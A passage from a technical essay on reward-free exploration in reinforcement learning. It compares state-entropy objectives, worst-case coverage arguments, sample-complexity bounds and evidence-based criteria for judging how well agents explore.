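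The usual remedy is an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers before the algorithm measures distances. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* describes two kinds, learned encoders and fixed ones with random weights. A designer might train an encoder to predict which action the agent took between two images. Static is little help in that prediction, so the training does little to make the encoder represent it. RE3, a 2021 method, uses random weights, and according to *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026), it explores competitively without training an additional model. This suggests that an encoder doesn't always need careful design. However, random combinations of pixels generally keep large differences between images large, including those caused by static, so they don't solve that problem.

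SEMDICE's results are weak evidence that learned representations help. After a short period of training on specific tasks, SEMDICE came second to CIC, which learns a set of distinct skills and its own representation. CIC differs in other ways too, so the representation may not explain its lead. Lee and colleagues suggest that adding representation learning would help SEMDICE, and they leave image-based tasks to future work.

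The designer also chooses whose observations to count. If two robots each split their time evenly between two rooms, the entropy of each robot's position is log 2, or 0.69, whether they move together or independently. The entropy of their joint positions is 0.69 if they always move together and 1.39 if they move independently. The joint measure therefore distinguishes the two cases, but it makes it harder to tell how much each robot contributed.

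Defenders of entropy objectives can reply that hand-written rewards also need good features, and that one encoder can serve many tasks. With state marginal matching, the designer can also favor some states through the target distribution, which other people can see and change. But the target is a density over the chosen features, so the designer still has to decide how to describe a state.

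## Whether covering states is what exploration needs

An agent explores to do better on a later task, and visiting states evenly is useful only if it helps with that. The agent may carry over its policy, as a starting point for further learning, or its data, which a planner can use to choose actions. Visiting states evenly suits the first use better than the second, and the agent can still miss a rule that a single action would have revealed.

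### A worst-case argument for even coverage

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues set out an argument that Benjamin Eysenbach, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine published in 2022. Pretraining gives the agent a policy with state occupancy d₀. Somebody then announces a reward r, and the agent adapts by moving to a new occupancy d. The total cost is

(best possible return under r − return of d under r) + KL(d‖d₀).

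The bracketed term is the regret. The divergence is an information-theoretic penalty that grows as the adapted behaviour moves away from the pretrained one. The agent chooses d after the reward is given, but the designer has to choose d₀ beforehand and does so for the worst-case reward.

Let d⁺ be the best occupancy for the announced reward. Moving all the way to d⁺ removes the regret and costs KL(d⁺‖d₀), so the total never has to be higher than that. For some rewards the agent can't do better. If r(s) = log(d⁺(s)/d₀(s)), the cost of moving to any d is at least

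KL(d⁺‖d₀) + KL(d‖d⁺),

and the second term is zero only at d⁺ itself. The designer should therefore choose d₀ to make the largest possible KL(d⁺‖d₀) as small as possible.

Suppose a later task may require the agent to spend all its time in a single state, which could be any of them. The largest divergence is then log(1/d₀(s)), where s is the least visited state. With three states and shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this is log 5, or 1.61. Equal shares give the lowest possible value, log 3, or 1.10.

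### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that a later task could require any distribution over states. Lee and colleagues draw the uniform distribution inside the achievable region but don't state this as a condition, and even that condition would not be enough for the argument to hold.

In a variant of the fork with γ = 0.9, one action at START always leads to A, and the other leads to A or B with equal probability. An agent that always takes the random action splits its later visits evenly between A and B, which gives the highest possible state entropy, 0.949. No policy can reach B in more than half of its runs, so no later task can require that.

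| Pretrained policy | Later visits to A and B | Cost if the reward is in A | Cost if the reward is in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the random action | 50–50 | 0.624 | 0 |
| The certain action 60% of the time | 80–20 | 0.201 | 0.201 |

The 80–20 split has the lowest worst-case cost. Even coverage explores B more than necessary, because the agent can never spend more than half its time there. In the original fork, the agent can commit fully to either room, so the even split is best under both criteria.

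The divergence penalty is also a strong assumption. The formula counts each nat of divergence as one unit of lost return, but nothing ties this rate to the number of training steps an agent needs. The penalty also ignores whether the agent knows how to reach the states that the new reward favours. A designer who knows which tasks are likely also has no reason to prepare for the worst one.

### Whether coverage speeds up later tasks

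URLB, a benchmark that Michael Laskin and colleagues published in 2021, tests pretrained policies as starting points. An agent acts for two million steps without a task reward, then gets 100,000 steps with one. The twelve tasks require a simulated walker to stand, walk, run or flip, a four-legged robot to stand, walk, run or jump, and a robot arm to reach one of four positions.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues ran each method ten times per task, for a total of 120 runs per method. SEMDICE adapted significantly better than earlier entropy methods and methods based on prediction error. This is the most direct recent support for the idea that covering states prepares an agent for later tasks. But the skill-learning method CIC beat SEMDICE despite a lower estimated entropy on the walker and the arm, so beyond some level of coverage, how fast an agent adapts depends on something else.

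The paper also notes that some competing policies hardly moved, while its own always did. On tasks such as walking and running, an agent that already moves has a head start whether or not it visits states evenly, so part of the gain may come from the movement itself.

Pretraining also takes many steps. With it, four tasks on one body take 2.4 million steps in total, or 600,000 per task. To tell whether pretraining saves steps, we need to know how well an agent would do after 600,000 steps of ordinary training, and we can't learn that from a ranking of pretraining methods.

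### Collecting data for any later reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, judge exploration by how useful the collected data are for planning. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes of H steps without seeing any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a policy within ε of the best one, using only the recorded data. An adversary may choose the reward after exploration ends, and the same data must work for any number of rewards. The aim is to minimize K.

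Their algorithm uses a long list of ordinary fixed rewards instead of an occupancy objective.

1. For each state and each step of the episode, pay the agent 1 for being in that state at that step and nothing otherwise. Train on this reward and keep the resulting policies.
2. Change these policies so that they choose actions at random once they reach the target state.
3. Pick policies at random from the whole collection, run them and record what happens.
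4. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting, then plan for whatever reward arrives.

The agent visits each state roughly in proportion to the highest probability with which any policy could reach it, so the resulting data aren't uniform. In one of their examples, the best policy reaches a certain state only one time in a million. The algorithm can neglect such a state because even a large reward there would barely change the return. It neglects a state at a given step if no policy reaches it at that step with a probability above ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states. There are SH combinations of state and step, and each could be worth at most H points, so neglecting all of them loses at most SH × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2.

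For the remaining states, Jin and colleagues prove that a number of episodes of the order of

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε

is enough, ignoring logarithms, where A is the number of actions. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least the order of S²AH²/ε². With a reward known in advance, SAH²/ε² is enough, so preparing for every reward costs an extra factor of S.

They call the two bounds nearly matching, which is true of their dependence on S, A and ε when ε is very small. With 10 states and 100 steps, the second term of the upper bound is the larger one until ε falls below about a millionth of a point. The lower bound applies only to agents that must be ready for every reward. They leave open whether preparing for one fixed but hidden reward would take less exploration.

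### Where even coverage falls short as data

Jin and colleagues say that a policy with exactly the maximum state entropy would have a coverage property similar to theirs. A policy with nearly the maximum can still miss some states entirely. If an agent can reach 1,000 rooms equally easily but divides its time evenly among only 999 of them, its entropy is log 1,000 − log 999, or about 0.001 nats, below the maximum. Yet it learns nothing about the remaining room, where the later reward may be.

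To rule this out, the error in the entropy has to shrink in proportion to 1/S. They calculate that the method of Hazan and colleagues would then need a number of episodes that grows as S⁵. This matches the first term of the bound given earlier for that method, but the second term would grow faster, as S⁹.

Random transitions cause a different problem. The proof of the lower bound uses a state where every action leads at random to one of many other states, with slightly different probabilities for each action. If the agent knows the reward beforehand, it only has to estimate the average reward for each action, and the number of tries this takes doesn't depend on how many outcomes there are. If it has to prepare for any reward that might be given later, it must learn the whole distribution. Estimating the probabilities of a fair hundred-sided die takes about 100 times as many throws as estimating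 those of a fair coin to the same total error.

The outcomes may need hardly any visits. In the proof, they are states that the agent never leaves, so it has nothing to learn there. Uniform coverage would still require the agent to spend as much time in each of them as in the state with the unknown probabilities.

Later work kept this definition of the problem and improved the methods. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the separate reward for each state. It adapts a 1994 algorithm to reduce the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward, and needs fewer episodes than Jin and colleagues' method. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two phases beyond small tables of states. Its agent also follows a reward while exploring, but recomputes that reward for every episode.

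### Weighting visits by difficulty

A designer can keep the occupancy objective and change the target. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, give each state-action pair a weight μ(s,a) for how important it is or how hard it is to learn. Their objectives all have the gradient

(μ(s,a) / d(s,a))^ρ,

which serves as the reward. A pair with half the visits that its weight calls for earns 2 when ρ = 1, 4 when ρ = 2 and 1,024 when ρ = 10, compared with 1 for a pair that has exactly its due. At ρ = 1, the objective is to minimise the KL divergence from the normalised weights to the occupancy. As ρ grows, it approaches the goal of making the worst-covered pair as well covered as possible. If the agent can achieve visits exactly proportional to the weights, the solution is the same for every ρ, so ρ matters only when it can't.

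For learning transition probabilities, the weight comes from the variance of the outcome,

c(s,a) = the sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a) (1 − P(s′|s,a)), with μ = √c.

At ρ = 2, maximising the objective then minimises the average squared error of the estimated probabilities. Suppose one action has two equally likely outcomes, and another has outcomes with probabilities of 99% and 1%. Their variances are 0.5 and 0.02, so the first action should get 83% of the visits. This lowers the squared error by 31% compared with equal visits.

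The best allocation of samples depends heavily on how error is measured. A hundred-sided die should get only 1.4 times as many throws as a coin if the goal is to reduce squared error, but about 100 times as many if the goal is to reduce the total error, which determines how well the agent can plan for any reward.

The variances are hard to use in practice because they depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent is supposed to learn. Gu and colleagues analyse the case where the agent already knows these probabilities and say that the algorithm extends to the case where it doesn't. They also assume that every policy's long-run visits settle to a single distribution, which is not true of the fork. Under these conditions the error shrinks as 1/t^(1/3) after t steps, so halving it takes eight times as many steps.

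Variance weights also keep the agent returning to a television showing static throughout exploration, because the target share of time there doesn't fall as the estimates improve. These visits are useful only if the distribution of pictures is still unknown and a later reward may depend on it.

### What a history can stand in for

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares policies by the evidence they collect about unknown rules. It starts with a set of possible worlds, each a complete rule for how the environment responds. The agent doesn't know which world it is in. One policy explores at least as well as another if its history can replace the other's in the following sense.

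1. The agent follows its own policy for some number of steps and records the history.
2. A decoder, which may use random numbers but doesn't know the world, turns this record into an imitation of what the other policy would have seen from the start.
3. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of the imitated and the real histories, for the best decoder in the world where it does worst.
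4. For every length of the other policy's history, the error must approach zero as the agent collects more steps.

If this works in one direction only, the first policy strictly dominates the second.

Their example for state entropy uses the same three states and two actions as above, with the certain action now called TEST and the other RANDOM. Here, the agent doesn't know where TEST leads. In one world it always leads to A, and in the other always to B. RANDOM tosses a fair coin in both worlds, and the agent then stays where it is.

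If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, its state entropy in either world is

0.325 + 0.9 h((1+p)/2), where h(x) = −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x).

This is highest at p = 0, so every entropy maximiser chooses RANDOM, for an entropy of 0.949. TEST scores only 0.325.

RANDOM produces the same histories in both worlds, so a decoder that has to imitate the result of TEST can only guess, and its error is 1/2. But an agent that tested can imitate RANDOM by tossing its own coin. TEST therefore strictly dominates RANDOM, the policy with the highest state entropy.

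The missing knowledge can reduce the reward an agent gets on a later task. Suppose that task gives a reward of 1 for each step in A. In the world where TEST leads to A, an agent that knows this gets 0.9, while an agent that has only ever chosen RANDOM can guarantee itself only 0.45.

Covering actions as well as states can lead an agent to test, but the agent does so because it tries everything, and it would try a second useless action just as readily. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises entropy over state-action pairs chooses TEST in about 17% of runs, so it has an 85% chance of testing at least once in ten runs. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues would also try both actions at START.

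### Which other rewards fail

For several other objectives, Viteri and colleagues use a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then blanks the display. Playing keeps the display active, showing random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. An inspecting agent can imitate the display with random numbers, but a playing agent can't imitate the answer that inspecting would have given, because the alarm may still ring after any period of silence.

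A count bonus favours the display because it keeps showing different symbols. Over 10,000 steps, an inspecting agent earns a total bonus of at most 202, while an agent that keeps the display active can earn at least 279.

| Objective | What it rewards | Test | Error of its best policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| State entropy | evenly spread states | three states | 1/2 |
| Count bonus, 64 steps or more | rarely seen observations | alarm | 1/2 |
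| Surprise, discounted | observations the agent thought unlikely | alarm | 1/2 |
| Empowerment, discounted | influence over a later observation | alarm | 1/2 |
| Maximum occupancy | random actions and random next states | five states | 1/3 |
| DIAYN | skills that the state gives away, and random actions | five states | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Information gain, discounted | less uncertainty about the world | alarm | 0 |

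The errors come from different tests, so they don't rank the objectives.

Rewarding any change of belief can also fail. One such reward sums the absolute changes in the probabilities the agent assigns to the worlds. It works on the alarm but fails when the agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or three of them one at a time. At γ = 0.9, the four bits earn 1.875 and the three bits earn 2.71, because the agent is rewarded for each separate change of belief. Information gain measures the reduction in uncertainty, so it gives 4 for the four bits and 2.71 for the three.

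Even with information gain, what the objective favours depends on how the designer adds up the gain. In the alarm example, without discounting, every policy eventually collects the same two bits, so the objective no longer favours inspecting. Viteri and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are finitely many worlds, all possible under the agent's initial beliefs, because total information gain then rises with every strict improvement in exploration.

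The alarm results depend heavily on requiring the decoder to succeed in every world. Under the initial beliefs in the paper, a playing agent that has heard no alarm in ten checks should put the chance of a later one at about one in a thousand. Most people would consider the question nearly settled, but the error stays at 1/2 because an alarm could always come later. The three-state example is more convincing because it has only two worlds and the entropy maximiser never learns anything about which one it is in.

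### From exact optima to learning agents

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement, from a weighted sum of the errors over an infinite list of experiments. They prove that no algorithm can compute such a score for every computable policy. In some environments, no policy can learn everything. For example, if the agent may read only one of two unknown bits and reads the first with probability s, its errors for the two bits are (1−s)/2 and s/2.

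A small planning study compares simpler objectives with versions of the score that a computer can optimise. It uses 22 synthetic sets of four or eight worlds. For each objective, the study computes policies from the known response probabilities, then checks whether a policy's history can reproduce six three-step reference experiments with an error of at most 0.02.

| Objective, with five steps to collect evidence | Sets of worlds where all six succeeded |
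|---|---|
| Random actions | 4 of 22 |
| Count bonus | 5 of 22 |
| Information gain | 8 of 22 |
| Squared change in beliefs (Brier) | 10 of 22 |
| Lowest average reproduction error | 14 of 22 |
| Lowest worst-case reproduction error | 16 of 22 |

The count bonus did barely better than acting at random. However, the study didn't include state entropy, and its analysis was designed after the cases had been examined. In an earlier benchmark by the same authors, an objective based on reproduction error tied with the Brier reward on five of ten sets of worlds and lost to it on the other five.

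These results describe policies that maximise each objective exactly, not agents that learned from experience. An agent in training may pick up the missing evidence along the way. In the three-state example, Hazan and colleagues' algorithm would choose TEST repeatedly before settling on RANDOM, because it first has to try every action. A designer who kept the training data would then have the answer, but would not get it by keeping only the final policy and running it in a new building, where TEST may lead somewhere else.
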